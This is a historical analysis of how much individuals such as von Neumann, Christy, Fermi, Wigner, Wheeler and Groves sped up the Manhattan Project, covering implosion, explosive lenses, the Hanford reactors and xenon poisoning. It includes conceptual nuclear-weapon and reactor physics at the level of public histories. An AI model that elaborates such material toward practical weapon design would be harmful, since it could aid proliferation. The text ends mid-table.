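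Seth Neddermeyer, another Caltech physicist, heard the lectures and enthusiastically took up the idea. He realised that explosives could bring the material together faster than a gun could. This would leave less time for stray neutrons to start a chain reaction too early, which would blow the bomb apart with little effect. Oppenheimer agreed to a small programme. At an explosives laboratory in Pennsylvania, Neddermeyer saw a charge squeeze an iron pipe shut, and on 4 July 1943 his group fired its first tests at Los Alamos.

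The group got little help. The laboratory treated implosion as a backup and organized its buildings and staff around the gun, according to the *Technical Review to August 1944*, which David Hawkins wrote just after the war for the official *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). Parsons, the naval captain in charge of ordnance, had good reasons to prefer the gun in mid-1943. The Navy knew how to design and test guns, but nobody had a reliable way even to observe an implosion.

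Hawkins also notes that people at Los Alamos discussed larger charges, explosive lenses and the possible benefits of compression in the spring and summer of 1943, but could do very little about them. Later writers have credited von Neumann with a part in all of these ideas. Hawkins thought nobody could reliably list who had thought of what and when, because rough ideas kept coming back in a more definite form.

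### Fast assembly and compression

Von Neumann already knew a good deal about explosives. As an Army consultant, he had been studying shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armour. At Los Alamos, he and Parsons first recommended assembling the bomb with a shaped charge, but he soon abandoned that idea for Neddermeyer's sphere.

Von Neumann proposed using much more explosive than Neddermeyer had. With a large enough charge, the metal moves so fast that the energy needed to deform it hardly matters, which also makes the motion easier to estimate. Rough calculations suggested that the material would come together quickly enough to beat the chain reaction even if there were many stray neutrons. This was welcome news for the chemists, who had been trying to keep the worst of the neutron-producing impurities in plutonium below one part per million.

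An implosion would also compress the metal, which was even more important. Neutrons travel a shorter distance through denser metal before they hit another nucleus, so a smaller amount can sustain a chain reaction. In *John von Neumann suggesting an implosion*, Teller described how he and von Neumann realised over dinner that the metal would compress. Von Neumann had assumed that it could not. In that case, the metal would have to speed up as it converged on the centre, because it would have less room, and accelerating it that much would require enormous pressure. Teller had learned at a conference on the Earth's interior that a far lower pressure compresses the iron at the planet's centre. The pressure in von Neumann's implosion would therefore compress the metal, contrary to his assumption.

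The evidence for von Neumann's part in this is strong. Hawkins, writing within four years of the visit, credits him with proposing the fast implosion. Chadwick and Chadwick studied the laboratory's archives for *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) and found that the main contribution of von Neumann's 1943 patent was to use a large mass of explosive to compress plutonium. Teller's share is less certain because the evidence for it is mainly what he said and wrote decades later. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis, who worked with both men, said in Aspray's *An Interview with Nicolas C. Metropolis* (1987) that he was unsure whether Neddermeyer or von Neumann had first recognised the benefit of compression.

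Von Neumann and Teller contributed calculation more than insight. Other people had raised larger charges and compression as possibilities, but von Neumann and Teller worked out in an evening how large the effects might be. Teller said he did not know why nobody at Los Alamos had done something so simple before. That suggests somebody else could have done it, but nobody had in the five months since Serber's lectures.

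### How far he changed the leaders' minds

The laboratory's leaders reacted quickly. According to Seidel, Groves chided Parsons for concentrating on the "safer" gun, and Teller scolded a colleague who had worked on implosion for overlooking its efficiency. On 28 October 1943 the Governing Board, a council of senior staff that advised Oppenheimer, decided to strengthen the implosion programme. George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist who headed wartime research on explosives, also became a consultant to the laboratory that autumn.

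Hawkins describes von Neumann's visit as the "decisive change" in the laboratory's view of implosion. But he adds that the programme's real priority rose slowly, since Parsons's engineers could not change direction immediately. Implosion reached the same priority as the gun only at the end of 1943, so Teller exaggerated when he remembered it becoming the top priority after one morning's conversation.

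Von Neumann brought his authority and his argument at the same time, so it is hard to tell which persuaded people. The best evidence that his authority mattered is that the laboratory had already discussed larger charges and compression without doing much about either. But he also gave Oppenheimer a new reason to act by arguing that implosion might produce a bomb sooner and with less material. Metropolis offered a more ordinary explanation for his influence, which was that von Neumann wrote his ideas down in a formal report that other people could read and think about.

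### The lens and the first numerical method

An explosion spreads outwards from where it starts. If a sphere of explosive goes off at many points, the spreading waves collide and push unevenly on the metal inside. Explosive lenses reshape the waves so that they converge on the centre, much as a glass lens focuses light.

Von Neumann has a weaker claim to the lens than to compression. Seidel credits him with suggesting in September 1943 that shaped charges could produce a converging wave, and later with a workable design. According to Hawkins, however, the suggestion that mattered came in the spring of 1944 from James Tuck, a British physicist who had worked on shaped charges in England. Brown and Borovina report that Neddermeyer, Tuck and von Neumann applied jointly for a patent on the lens system used at Trinity, and that Elizabeth Boggs, a chemist at the Pennsylvania explosives laboratory,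 had independently developed a similar lens. The lens was therefore invented independently more than once, and Los Alamos would probably have had one without von Neumann, with little or no delay.

At first nobody wanted to use explosive lenses. The method was completely untried, and the staff hoped that setting off the explosive at enough points would give an even implosion without them. They learned from experiments in the winter and spring of 1944 that it would not. Von Neumann may have done more for the lens by getting those experiments expanded than by helping to invent it.

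Late in 1943 he also proposed the laboratory's first numerical method for following an implosion through time. Rudolf Peierls arrived from Britain in February 1944 with another method, based on his work on blast waves in air, and Lewis says the Theoretical Division adopted Peierls's method. Both methods handled strong shock waves badly, so the two men and several colleagues went on improving them. Although von Neumann's method came first, it can hardly have saved any time, because the machines needed for a realistic calculation did not arrive until April.

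The laboratory also didn't owe those machines to von Neumann. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, writes that he urged their use on his first visit. But the laboratory ordered them for calculating critical masses for the gun-type bomb, and Metropolis remembered that people were considering them before von Neumann arrived.

### Kistiakowsky, Peierls and Christy

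Kistiakowsky joined the staff early in 1944 and took charge of the implosion programme in April. By then he had most of a new explosives site, built between December 1943 and May 1944. Experimenters had also developed ways to observe an implosion with X-rays, high-speed photographs and magnetic fields.

The new methods revealed problems. Photographs showed jets of metal shooting ahead of the rest, though someone suggested these were optical illusions. In May the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor warned that when a light material pushed against a heavy one, as it would in an implosion, the boundary between them could become unstable. Kistiakowsky wrote a half-joking forecast that spring in which the test failed in November or December and he went mad. Eight months after von Neumann's first visit, the laboratory understood an ideal implosion fairly well but increasingly doubted that it could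 produce one.

In June 1944 Peierls took over the implosion theory group from Teller, who preferred to work on a hydrogen bomb. Chadwick and Chadwick quote a 1949 letter in which Hans Bethe, the head of the Theoretical Division, called Peierls his most effective group leader. Bethe wrote that it had been impossible to find another competent senior theorist for the job without crippling other work. He was a friend of Peierls, but he had faced the staffing problem himself. Few claims made for famous people include such direct testimony about who could have replaced them, and nobody seems to have left anything as specific about von Neumann.

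In September 1944 Robert Christy, a member of Peierls's group, found a way to avoid much of the trouble with uneven implosions. The laboratory had planned to collapse a hollow shell of plutonium. Christy proposed a solid ball, which would be less efficient but would leave the metal little room to move unevenly. He later called it "the worst implosion you could design", but said it would convince the doubters. According to Teller, when Conant heard about it he muttered that this was the first time he had really thought implosion would work.

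The core in Christy's design was a solid ball, already assembled, so the explosives could only compress it. The design would have made no sense to anyone who thought of implosion only as a faster way than a gun to assemble the core. Von Neumann and Teller's work on compression was therefore a necessary step towards the bomb that the laboratory tested, even though that bomb used a different core from the one they had in mind.

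The patent on the solid core, filed in January 1946, names both Christy and Peierls, and the historian Lorna Arnold wrote that the idea was Peierls's. Chadwick and Chadwick found earlier drafts of the patent in the archives. Christy wrote the first in 1945 as the sole inventor, and Peierls added his own name by hand when he reviewed it after the war. Peierls wrote in a progress report of September 1944 that Christy had made some estimates of how a solid core would perform, and he referred to "Christy's idea" in a 1986 interview. Chadwick and Chadwick conclude that Christy originated the design and that Peierls earned his place on the patent through his calculations.

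Chadwick and Chadwick make a good case for crediting Christy. Christy's draft alone would prove little, since he was claiming the credit, but Peierls had every reason to object and did not. They also checked von Neumann's 1943 patent, which included designs with a solid component, but these were more complicated and less robust than Christy's.

The interviewer asked Peierls whether somebody else would have thought of the solid core, and he said he didn't know. He thought that without it the laboratory would have kept reducing the hollow shell's problems and would have been less confident at the final test. Teller wrote that the same suggestion would have saved a great deal of effort if it had been made earlier. If that is right, Christy may have saved about as much time as von Neumann did.

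### The computing groups

Two groups did most of the laboratory's large calculations. One used desk calculators and grew to 25 people. At first it was mostly women from the laboratory town, many of them married to scientists. The other ran IBM punched-card machines. In an implosion problem, a deck of cards recorded the state of the materials at one moment, and about a dozen operations on different machines advanced the calculation by one small step in time. Naomi Livesay, the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on such machines, programmed them by wiring their control boards. She also trained the operators, most of whom were soldiers with technical backgrounds.

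According to Lewis, the first problem took three months, and the group later cut the time to about three weeks. The physicist Richard Feynman thought the soldiers worked slowly partly because nobody had told them what the work was for. He got Oppenheimer's permission to tell them, and they began devising their own improvements. They had been running one problem at a time, which left some machines idle, so they colour-coded the cards to run two or three at once.

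Archer's dates suggest that the change was smaller. The machines arrived on 4 April 1944, and he says the first problem was finished in May, so it could not have taken three months. By Peierls's account, the group had completed seven problems by January 1945, about one every six weeks. It completed twelve between April and July 1945, about one every ten days. With two or three problems running at once, each would have taken three or four weeks, which fits Lewis's later figure. The group's output therefore roughly quadrupled, but the time per problem probably fell by much less. Some of the gain may also have come from new multiplying machines that IBM had built specially for the laboratory, which came into use in November 1944.

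The improvement also came late. Archer thinks Feynman spoke to the soldiers in about March 1945. OSTI's *final design*, part of the Department of Energy's history, dates the approval of the implosion design to the same month. Faster calculations could then help check the design, but not choose it. They would have been more useful in the autumn of 1944, when the calculations for Christy's core were queued behind earlier problems. The machines reached the core only around January, as their eighth problem, and Peierls thought the laboratory would have wanted those results before making a decision.

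### The ten-month bound

Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun because of plutonium-240, an isotope that was hardly present in the first samples. Those samples came from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and emitted few enough neutrons for a fast gun to work. A reactor exposes plutonium to far more neutrons, and some atoms absorb one and become plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously and releases more neutrons. In the summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group examined plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge and found that a gun could not assemble it fast enough. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another huge separation plant, which nobody expected to finish in time.

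Segrè's group would have found this without von Neumann, and the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun roughly ten months after his first visit. He could therefore have brought forward the decision to take implosion seriously by at most about ten months, or less than nine counting from the Governing Board's decision in October 1943.

The effect on the finishing date could have been smaller. Somebody else might have made the case before July. Teller was already at Los Alamos, and Peierls and Tuck had arrived by April 1944 with useful experience from Britain. The laboratory also worked much harder on implosion after July 1944. Its staff grew from about 1,100 to over 2,500 within a year, and most of its effort went into this problem. If the earlier work had progressed at 40% of the later rate, ten months of it would have been worth only four months of later work.

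The effect could also have been larger. Extra staff cannot speed up everything, and the explosives site alone took five months to build. More seriously, the leaders might have judged implosion hopeless. Hawkins wrote that in the summer of 1944 implosion was "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one", and that the laboratory had strong reserves of techniques, trained people and morale. Without the previous winter's work, it would have had little more than Neddermeyer's small group.

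The table estimates how long the Trinity test would have been delayed in different circumstances, assuming that it was waiting for the design.

| What might have happened without von Neumann | When implosion would have become a priority | Delay to Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Teller or the British scientists make the same case | Spring 1944 | 0 to 3 months |
| The plutonium gun fails, and a larger staff catches up quickly | July 1944 | 3 to 5 months |
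| The plutonium gun fails, and every lost month costs a month | July 1944 | 9 to 10 months |
| The plutonium gun fails, and the leaders try to separate the isotopes first | 1945 or later | Over a year |

Without von Neumann, a delay of three to five months seems most likely. By July 1944 the government had invested heavily in Hanford and had no other use for its plutonium, so the leaders had strong reason to put more people on implosion. Blair's estimate of a full year would be right only if starting late delayed the bomb by more than the length of the lost head start. That is possible, but he gives no reason to think so.

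### Whether the design or the plutonium was ready last

If the test was waiting for plutonium instead, the design could have taken somewhat longer without delaying it. Brown and Borovina say the laboratory was working to a July 1945 deadline, chosen to match the arrival of the first significant quantity of reactor plutonium. A blog post, Weapons and Warfare's *The Right Stuff*, dates the first delivery from Hanford to 2 February 1945. The post is a weak source for an exact date, and the first delivery was probably only a small part of what the test needed. Trinity used the entire supply, so the laboratory cannot have had spare plutonium for long before the test.

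The explosives were not ready early either. When the leaders approved the design in March, they scheduled the test for 4 July. Kistiakowsky reported in April that his division's main gambles in research and design had succeeded, and that progress increasingly depended on the supply of manufactured parts. The test took place on 16 July, twelve days late. The explosive parts were therefore probably the last to be ready, but only by days or weeks.

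With so little slack, a design four months late would have delayed Trinity by about four months. Finishing the design four months early would have saved very little time, because the test would still have had to wait for plutonium. Von Neumann's help was valuable because it kept the design from falling behind plutonium production at Hanford, and more help of the same kind would have added almost nothing. Compression also reduced the amount of plutonium each bomb needed, so the laboratory would have had to wait longer for plutonium if nobody had recognised the value of compression.

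### Which bomb counts

The uranium gun bomb used at Hiroshima did not need implosion or von Neumann's work on it. The laboratory had thoroughly tested a faster gun for plutonium before abandoning that design, so the slower uranium gun posed no new basic difficulties. The staff were confident enough in it that they saw no need for a test explosion. The time von Neumann saved therefore depends greatly on which end point is chosen.

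| End point | Actual date | Likely date without von Neumann | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear explosion of any kind | 16 July 1945 | 6 August 1945, at Hiroshima | 3 weeks |
| First use of an atomic bomb in war | 6 August 1945 | 6 August 1945 | None |
| First test of a plutonium bomb | 16 July 1945 | October to December 1945 | 3 to 5 months |

The saving in the first row is small because the gun-type uranium bomb was another route to a nuclear explosion and was only three weeks behind. The dates assume the war continued long enough for the United States to use the uranium bomb as planned.

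Implosion mattered most for the number of bombs the United States could build. Lewis writes that the Manhattan Project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, but enough plutonium for several. If implosion had been late, the United States could not have built a second bomb until it had a working implosion design or more uranium. Von Neumann brought that second bomb forward by at most the three to five months he saved on implosion, and by less if Oak Ridge could have supplied uranium for another gun bomb sooner.

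## From Fermi's first reactor to plutonium at Hanford

The Trinity test also depended on plutonium from Hanford. Fermi built the first working reactor, Eugene Wigner led the design of the much larger ones at Hanford, and DuPont's engineers built them, so each could be credited with making the plutonium available sooner. The first Hanford reactor shut itself down soon after it started, and former colleagues have credited at least five people with the spare capacity that got it running again.

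### How a pile works

Each fission releases two or three neutrons, and the chain reaction continues if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. The neutrons emerge at about 20 million metres per second, and at such speeds the common isotope, uranium-238, tends to slow and capture them without splitting. Reed (2020) explains in *Piles of piles* that once neutrons slow to a couple of thousand metres per second, a uranium-235 nucleus is more than 200 times as likely to split as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture the neutron. Uranium-238 is about 140 times as common as uranium-235, so slow neutrons cause roughly 1.4 fissions for every capture by uranium-238.

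A pile therefore contains a moderator, a material that slows neutrons but absorbs few of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, but graphite and heavy water work. Fermi and Szilard spaced lumps of uranium through graphite so that most neutrons slowed down in the graphite, away from the uranium-238, which captures neutrons most easily at intermediate speeds.

Physicists judged a pile by its reproduction factor, k, the number of neutrons each neutron leads to in the next generation. They usually quoted k for an imaginary pile so large that no neutrons escape. A real pile loses some neutrons through its surface, so it needs a k above 1, and the smaller the excess, the bigger the pile has to be.

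Fermi wanted to know k before he had enough material for a full-sized pile. His answer was the exponential experiment, which Esposito and Pisanti (2008), in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a Nuclear Pile*, credit him with inventing. He built a column of graphite and uranium, typically 8 feet square and 11 feet high, and put a neutron source near the bottom. Indium foils at different heights became radioactive in proportion to the neutrons around them. The density of neutrons falls with height z as e^(−z/b), and the length b reveals k:

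1/b² = 2π²/a² − (k − 1)/M²

Here a is the width of the column, and M depends on how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. If k is 1, the density falls as it would from leakage alone, and if k is above 1, it falls more slowly. The same k can be used to calculate the size of a working pile. The smallest sphere that can sustain a chain reaction has a radius of πM/√(k − 1), so raising k from 1.01 to 1.04 halves the radius and cuts the material needed to an eighth.

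### What Fermi added to the material

Reed counts about 90 piles in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, including some 60 American and 20 German. He includes graphite stacks that held no uranium and counts rebuilt piles again, so the total is a better measure of effort than of the number of separate machines.

| Exponential pile | Date of report (1942) | What changed | k |
|---|---|---|---|
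| 1 | March | Uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| 2 | April | Dried, pressed lumps of oxide without cans | 0.918 |
| 9 | July | Very pure oxide | 1.004 |
| 10 | August | A different oxide, with less oxygen | 1.014 |
| 21 | October | Some layers of uranium metal | 1.035 |
| 27 | November | Better graphite, with oxide only | 1.039 |
| 29 | November | The same graphite, with four layers of metal | 1.09 |

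Nearly all the improvement came from better material. Fermi was presumably just as able in 1940, but more than a year passed between his second pile at Columbia and his third. In Chicago he built about 27 exponential piles in roughly six months, while Arthur Compton's laboratory was obtaining large amounts of graphite and uranium.

Others did about as well as Fermi with similar material. In Ottawa, George Laurence and Weldon Sargent packed a ton of uranium oxide into paper coffee bags, spread the bags through ten tons of graphite and reached a k of about 0.9, close to Fermi's first two results. The French group had found by January 1940 that placing the uranium in separate lumps reduced unwanted captures, and Kurt Diebner found the same arrangement in Germany in 1942. Several groups therefore found the lattice independently, and Fermi's lead did not depend on it.

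His larger contribution was to get a clear result from each pile and act on it. Besides the exponential experiment, he devised a "danger coefficient" for each impurity, so that engineers new to the subject could work out how much it would reduce k. The German work shows what could happen without this discipline. Diebner's cubes of uranium gave better results than Werner Heisenberg's plates in 1943, yet Heisenberg's group used plates in its next two large piles. The group adopted cubes in 1945 but hung them only 5 to 8 centimetres apart, although neutrons needed about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down.

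Material was a serious problem for the Germans too. After Walther Bothe wrongly rejected graphite, they depended on heavy water, which was scarce. Their last pile had about 1.5 tons of heavy water, while the first American heavy-water reactor had more than 6. A German physicist as able as Fermi might have spaced the uranium better or questioned the graphite result, but would still have needed a government willing to supply the material.

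Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who worked closely with Wigner, thought the chain reaction was easy enough for less able people to achieve. In *Eugene Wigner, Nuclear Engineer*, Weinberg (2002) doubted only that they could have gone from the first promising test pile to Hanford in two years. The Canadian result supports his view of the chain reaction. Without Fermi, the Chicago laboratory would probably have reached a chain reaction some months later, once it had the pure oxide and metal.

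### Whether the plant waited for the first reactor

Fermi's group began building Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1) on 16 November 1942, working in two twelve-hour shifts. The pile contained 385 tons of graphite, 40 tons of uranium oxide and 6 tons of uranium metal. Once a day the physicists withdrew the cadmium control rods, which absorb neutrons, and counted the neutrons in the pile. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count and plotted the result against the number of layers. The line would reach zero when the chain reaction became self-sustaining. By late November he could predict that this would happen at the 56th layer, and he added a 57th. On 2 December the pile ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt, a five-hundred-millionth of the power of a Hanford reactor.

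By then the production project was well under way. Esposito and Pisanti quote a participant who recalled that a large effort to plan the pilot and production reactors went ahead "on the assumption that CP-1 would succeed". According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, Groves issued a letter of intent to DuPont on 1 December, the day before the experiment. Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont engineer who watched CP-1 start, belonged to a committee reviewing the possible routes to a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Crawford Greenewalt’s Interview*, he said that the committee had written its report on the train before it reached Chicago, and had recommended continuing with plutonium.

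Greenewalt never considered the CP-1 experiment crucial. He said the physicists were sure that a chain reaction was possible, and if CP-1 had failed they would have looked for purer material and tried again. But he agreed that success helped "enormously" with morale. DuPont had not yet committed itself, so a failure might have made its directors hesitate.

The dates also suggest that CP-1 had slack. In December 1941, Compton planned a chain reaction by 1 October 1942, a pilot plant by 1 October 1943 and usable quantities of plutonium by the end of 1944. The chain reaction came two months late, but the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started on 4 November 1943, only about one month late. If the designers had been waiting for CP-1, they would have struggled to make up half the delay.

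They needed evidence from Fermi that k was comfortably above 1, and the exponential piles provided it. Esposito and Pisanti date a k of 1.04 to August 1942, while Reed's figures put it in the autumn, but both dates are earlier than CP-1. Failing to get k above 1 in 1942 would have been much more damaging than a delay of several weeks to CP-1.

### Wigner's water-cooled design

A reactor that made useful amounts of plutonium would also make a great deal of heat. Most early plans used helium to carry it away, because helium absorbs no neutrons. Wigner, who had trained as a chemical engineer before he became a theoretical physicist, thought that a helium-cooled reactor would have to run at 400 to 500°C. Engineers could solve the materials problems this would cause, but not quickly. He proposed cooling the reactor with ordinary water instead.

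Weinberg calls the choice of water brave, since nobody had yet produced a chain reaction and water would reduce k by perhaps 3%. That would lower a pile's k from 1.04 to 1.01, so the pile would need about twice the radius. In November 1942 Fermi's group tested the loss at Wigner's request by putting paraffin, which contains hydrogen as water does, inside the uranium lumps. This lowered k by 1.9%. By then uranium metal was also raising k well above 1.04, which made water a safer choice than it had been in the spring.

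Compton asked for a reactor of 500,000 kilowatts that would make 500 grams of plutonium a day from only 200 tons of uranium. In the design by Wigner's group, water flowed past aluminium-covered pieces of uranium, called slugs, inside tubes that ran through the graphite. Wigner said in *Eugene Wigner's Interview (1986)*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, that the design was sent to be typed about a week after CP-1 worked, so his group must have done nearly all of it beforehand.

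DuPont compared the water and helium designs and stopped work on helium. Greenewalt called Wigner's study "simply marvelous" and thought it had dealt with many of the engineering problems. DuPont could perhaps have chosen water cooling on its own, but it would have had to do a similar study first. Wigner's calculations therefore saved time, probably several months, because the company had only just begun to learn reactor physics.

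### Whether DuPont cost nine months

DuPont accepted the job on condition that it had complete control. Groves, who had brought the company in, told its officials that no other firm could do the job. The Chicago laboratory kept a subordinate role, though Wigner's group still reviewed every drawing.

Johnston's *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (2011) uses Greenewalt's diary to explain why DuPont distrusted the physicists' planning. DuPont wanted a plant that could run continuously, but the physicists had proposed running an early helium-filled pile for a month, letting it cool for a week or two and then taking it apart by remote control. A circular saw would cut through the copper jacket, and a crane with suction cups would move the radioactive graphite onto a conveyor belt.

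Wigner, by contrast, saw his own reactor as a simple, temporary one that his group could build quickly. The design in the January 1943 report was meant to last 100 days, long enough to make 50 kilograms of plutonium. In 1986 he still thought that the Hanford reactors could have been ready "probably nine months earlier". He complained that DuPont's people had to learn many things that the Chicago group already knew, and that many of the drawings had serious flaws.

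Fermi had a different objection. According to Greenewalt, he said DuPont should build a reactor quickly, find out why it didn't work and then build a second one that did. Greenewalt laughed and told him there was no time. The first reactor had to work, because replacing it might take another year.

Saving nine months would have moved the first startup to December 1943, about a year after Wigner finished his design, which is hard to believe. DuPont took about seven months to build just the Oak Ridge pilot reactor, which was air-cooled and designed for one megawatt, compared with 250 for each Hanford reactor. Hanford also needed chemical plants to extract the plutonium and a reliable way to seal thousands of slugs in aluminium. Greenewalt said that DuPont solved the sealing problem only at Hanford, and just in time. A better-informed builder could have saved some time on the drawings, but probably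 not nine months on the whole plant.

A smaller, quickly built reactor would also have been more vulnerable to the poisoning that stopped the real one. If Chicago had saved nine months and then taken Greenewalt's twelve months to build a replacement, the plutonium would have arrived three months later than it did. If the quick reactor had worked, Los Alamos would have had plutonium long before March 1945, when its leaders approved the implosion design. Early samples might have shown a few months sooner that the plutonium gun would fail, but Los Alamos would still have waited for the explosives for most of the nine months.

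Wigner later softened his view, saying in 1986 that the delay had mattered less than the physicists feared because the Germans turned out to be far behind. In his memoir he offered DuPont what *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Weinberg, 2004) calls "a silent apology" for having questioned the company's motives, but he never withdrew his claim that the delay was nine months.

### The shutdown of September 1944

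The first Hanford reactor started up on 26 September 1944. Operators withdrew the control rods, and by Greenewalt's account the power rose to about 10,000 kilowatts, 4% of the design figure. After some hours they had to pull the rods out further to maintain that power. Eventually the rods were all the way out, and the chain reaction stopped. The engineers suspected a water leak and dried the reactor with hot air, which made no difference. After several more hours, the reaction restarted on its own, ran for a while and stopped again.

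The cause was the decay of iodine-135 into xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, which has a half-life of about 6.6 hours and absorbs few neutrons. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about 9 hours and absorbs neutrons more readily than any other nucleus. Its neutron absorption, measured in units called barns, turned out to be about 3.5 million, compared with about 50,000 for the strongest absorber known before Hanford.

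The delay occurred because iodine from fission took hours to decay into xenon. The iodine already in the reactor kept producing xenon after the chain reaction had stopped, and the reactor could not begin to recover until xenon was decaying faster than iodine replaced it.

The table shows a simplified case in which a reactor runs steadily for 12 hours and then stops at once because it has no spare reactivity left (the excess of k over what it needs to keep running). Each percentage is relative to the amount of that substance that would be present after several days at the same power. The calculation ignores xenon made directly by fission and xenon destroyed by neutrons, both of which were minor at low power.

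| Hours after starting | State of the reactor | Iodine-135 | Xenon-135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Running, with the rods moving out | 47% | 10% |
| 12 | Stops | 72% | 29% |
| 18 | Stopped, with xenon at its peak | 38% | 37% |
| 28 | Able to restart | 13% | 29% |
| 36 | Fully recovered enough to run for some hours | 6% | 20% |

At Hanford the power faded gradually, which left less iodine to decay, so the reactor could revive sooner than in this example.

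John Wheeler, a physicist working for DuPont, recognised the pattern. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, he explained that the timing implied a parent nucleus whose daughter poisoned the reactor, and that he found iodine and xenon on a wall chart. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, his colleague Dale Babcock described a slightly slower process in which Wheeler picked three possible pairs and gave one to each of three teams. Babcock's team had xenon but was slow, so Wheeler came over and finished the calculation in about fifteen minutes. Esposito and Pisanti say that Fermi solved the problem independently, so the diagnosis would have taken little longer without Wheeler.

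Wheeler had worried about such a poison for much longer. He had calculated that a fission product would need a cross section above about 150,000 barns to cause serious trouble, three times the largest value then known. He and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of one in the pilot reactor. Its operators had not calibrated their measurements well enough to tell, and Babcock decided not to make enemies by insisting.

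### Who provided the extra channels

The operators overcame the xenon's effect by loading more uranium. The original design had about 1,500 fuel channels in a rough circle, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004 by using the corners of the graphite block. Filling the extra channels added fuel and widened the pile, which reduced the share of neutrons that escaped through the sides. For a similar shape, sideways leakage varies inversely with the area of the face, so 34% more channels would cut it by about a quarter. That left more neutrons to offset those the xenon absorbed. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) reports that the power settled once about 1,950 channels held fuel. The reactor reached full power in February 1945.

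Wheeler gave the credit to George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, who had questioned him about fission products and then insisted on a bigger reactor. But Graves said in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *George Graves's Interview* that there was "some mythology" in the story. In his version, Chicago recalculated its figures and asked for more tubes after DuPont's chief engineer had announced he would accept no further changes. DuPont gave way, and Graves and Greenewalt added a 10% margin to the new figure.

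Babcock remembered writing a letter with Wheeler and then, on a Saturday afternoon, joining Graves to ask DuPont's manufacturing managers for more holes in the blocks that would shield the front of the reactor. The blocks were nearly ready to leave the factory, and drilling the extra holes at Hanford would have been impractical. The managers agreed when they heard that the change would take about a week. Babcock's main argument to them was that instruments, safety rods and slightly thick tubes had been reducing the reactor's spare reactivity, rather than anything about fission products. He compared a reserve to money in the bank.

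Bankoff, who had worked on the reactor, instead credited Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort. He said Worthington had ordered a one-third margin, which was normal in chemical engineering. Weinberg replied that, according to Volney Wilson, who was there, Fermi had been the first to suggest 2,004 tubes. But two years earlier, Weinberg had reported Wilson as saying that Fermi suggested that the operators fill the spare tubes after the shutdown.

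The figures in these accounts are easier to reconcile than the stories. Going from 1,500 to 2,004 tubes is an increase of 34%, which matches Worthington's third. Graves's 10% also fits if Chicago's last request had already raised the design to about 1,820 tubes, but that is conjecture, and Weinberg's 2002 article complicates it by giving Wigner's design 1,695. The original limit was partly due to a uranium shortage, during which Compton had allowed Wigner only 200 tons. By the time DuPont enlarged the reactor, about 250 tons were available.

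Except for Greenewalt's 1965 interview, these recollections date from more than forty years after the events. They agree that the enlargement went through DuPont before anyone knew how strongly xenon absorbs neutrons, but they cannot establish who first proposed it. Wheeler and Babcock's letter and DuPont's dated drawings would be better evidence of when the number changed and the stated reason, though neither would capture a suggestion that Fermi or Graves made in conversation.

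### The delay without them

Greenewalt thought DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor if it had not made room for more uranium. This was probably too pessimistic. A reactor running at lower power makes less xenon, so the operators could have looked for a power level it could sustain. Babcock estimated that the reactor would probably have produced no more than 100 grams of plutonium a day at first, instead of the planned 250. Output would then have risen slowly as neutrons burned up impurities in the graphite.

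Three reactors at that rate would have made 300 grams a day. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms, which would have taken 20 days to produce instead of 8 (or 11, by Reed's lower figure for full output). The delay would have been longer than this difference, because at low power each slug has to stay in the reactor longer to build up the same amount of plutonium. A delay of one to three months seems likely. Because Los Alamos had so little slack in its schedule, Trinity and Nagasaki would have been delayed by most of that time, but Hiroshima would not have been delayed, because its bomb used uranium.

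Engineering convention alone would have prevented part of this delay. A 10% margin on the original 1,500 channels would have given 1,650, enough to raise the power somewhat but well short of the 1,950 the reactor needed. A margin of one-third would have been enough, and if Bankoff was right that Worthington chose it as a matter of routine, Wheeler's warnings saved no time. If Graves was right that the margin was 10%, the extra channels also depended on Chicago's recalculation and on people willing to reopen a finished design. In that case, Wheeler may have saved several weeks, or a month or two, by helping to persuade them, but not the year Greenewalt feared.

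## Groves and Oppenheimer as managers

General Leslie Groves brought DuPont into the plutonium work and approved the Hanford site within about four months of taking over the Manhattan Project. His biographer, Robert Norris, bases much of his case for Groves on early decisions like these. Norris, who calls Groves the project's "indispensable man", told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that without him the bomb would very probably not have been finished when it was. In a chapter on Groves's education at West Point, Norris says slightly more cautiously that without Groves the project might have failed, and "in any case it would have taken longer".

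Both statements would be true even if another general would have finished only a week later, and a week's difference would hardly make Groves indispensable. A better test is to ask, for each of his main decisions, how much his predecessors had already done and how soon another officer would have done the rest.

### What Groves inherited

The Army put Colonel James Marshall, Groves's immediate predecessor, in charge in June 1942. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Norris's Interview (2002)*, Norris says that Marshall moved slowly all summer and that Vannevar Bush and James Conant pressed the Army for someone faster. The Army appointed Groves on 17 September. He had been overseeing all the Army's building projects, including the Pentagon. In July 1942 alone, these projects cost over $700 million and employed a million men.

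Marshall had less authority than Groves. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Colonel James C. Marshall's Interview* describes him going back and forth between offices in search of approval. The Army formally established his organisation, the Manhattan Engineer District, only on 13 August, five weeks before it replaced him. Groves's orders gave him "complete charge of the entire project", and he became a brigadier general within a week. Much of that power came with the post, so some of the sudden change of pace in September would have happened without Groves.

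| Matter | Before 17 September 1942 | Under Groves |
|---|---|---|
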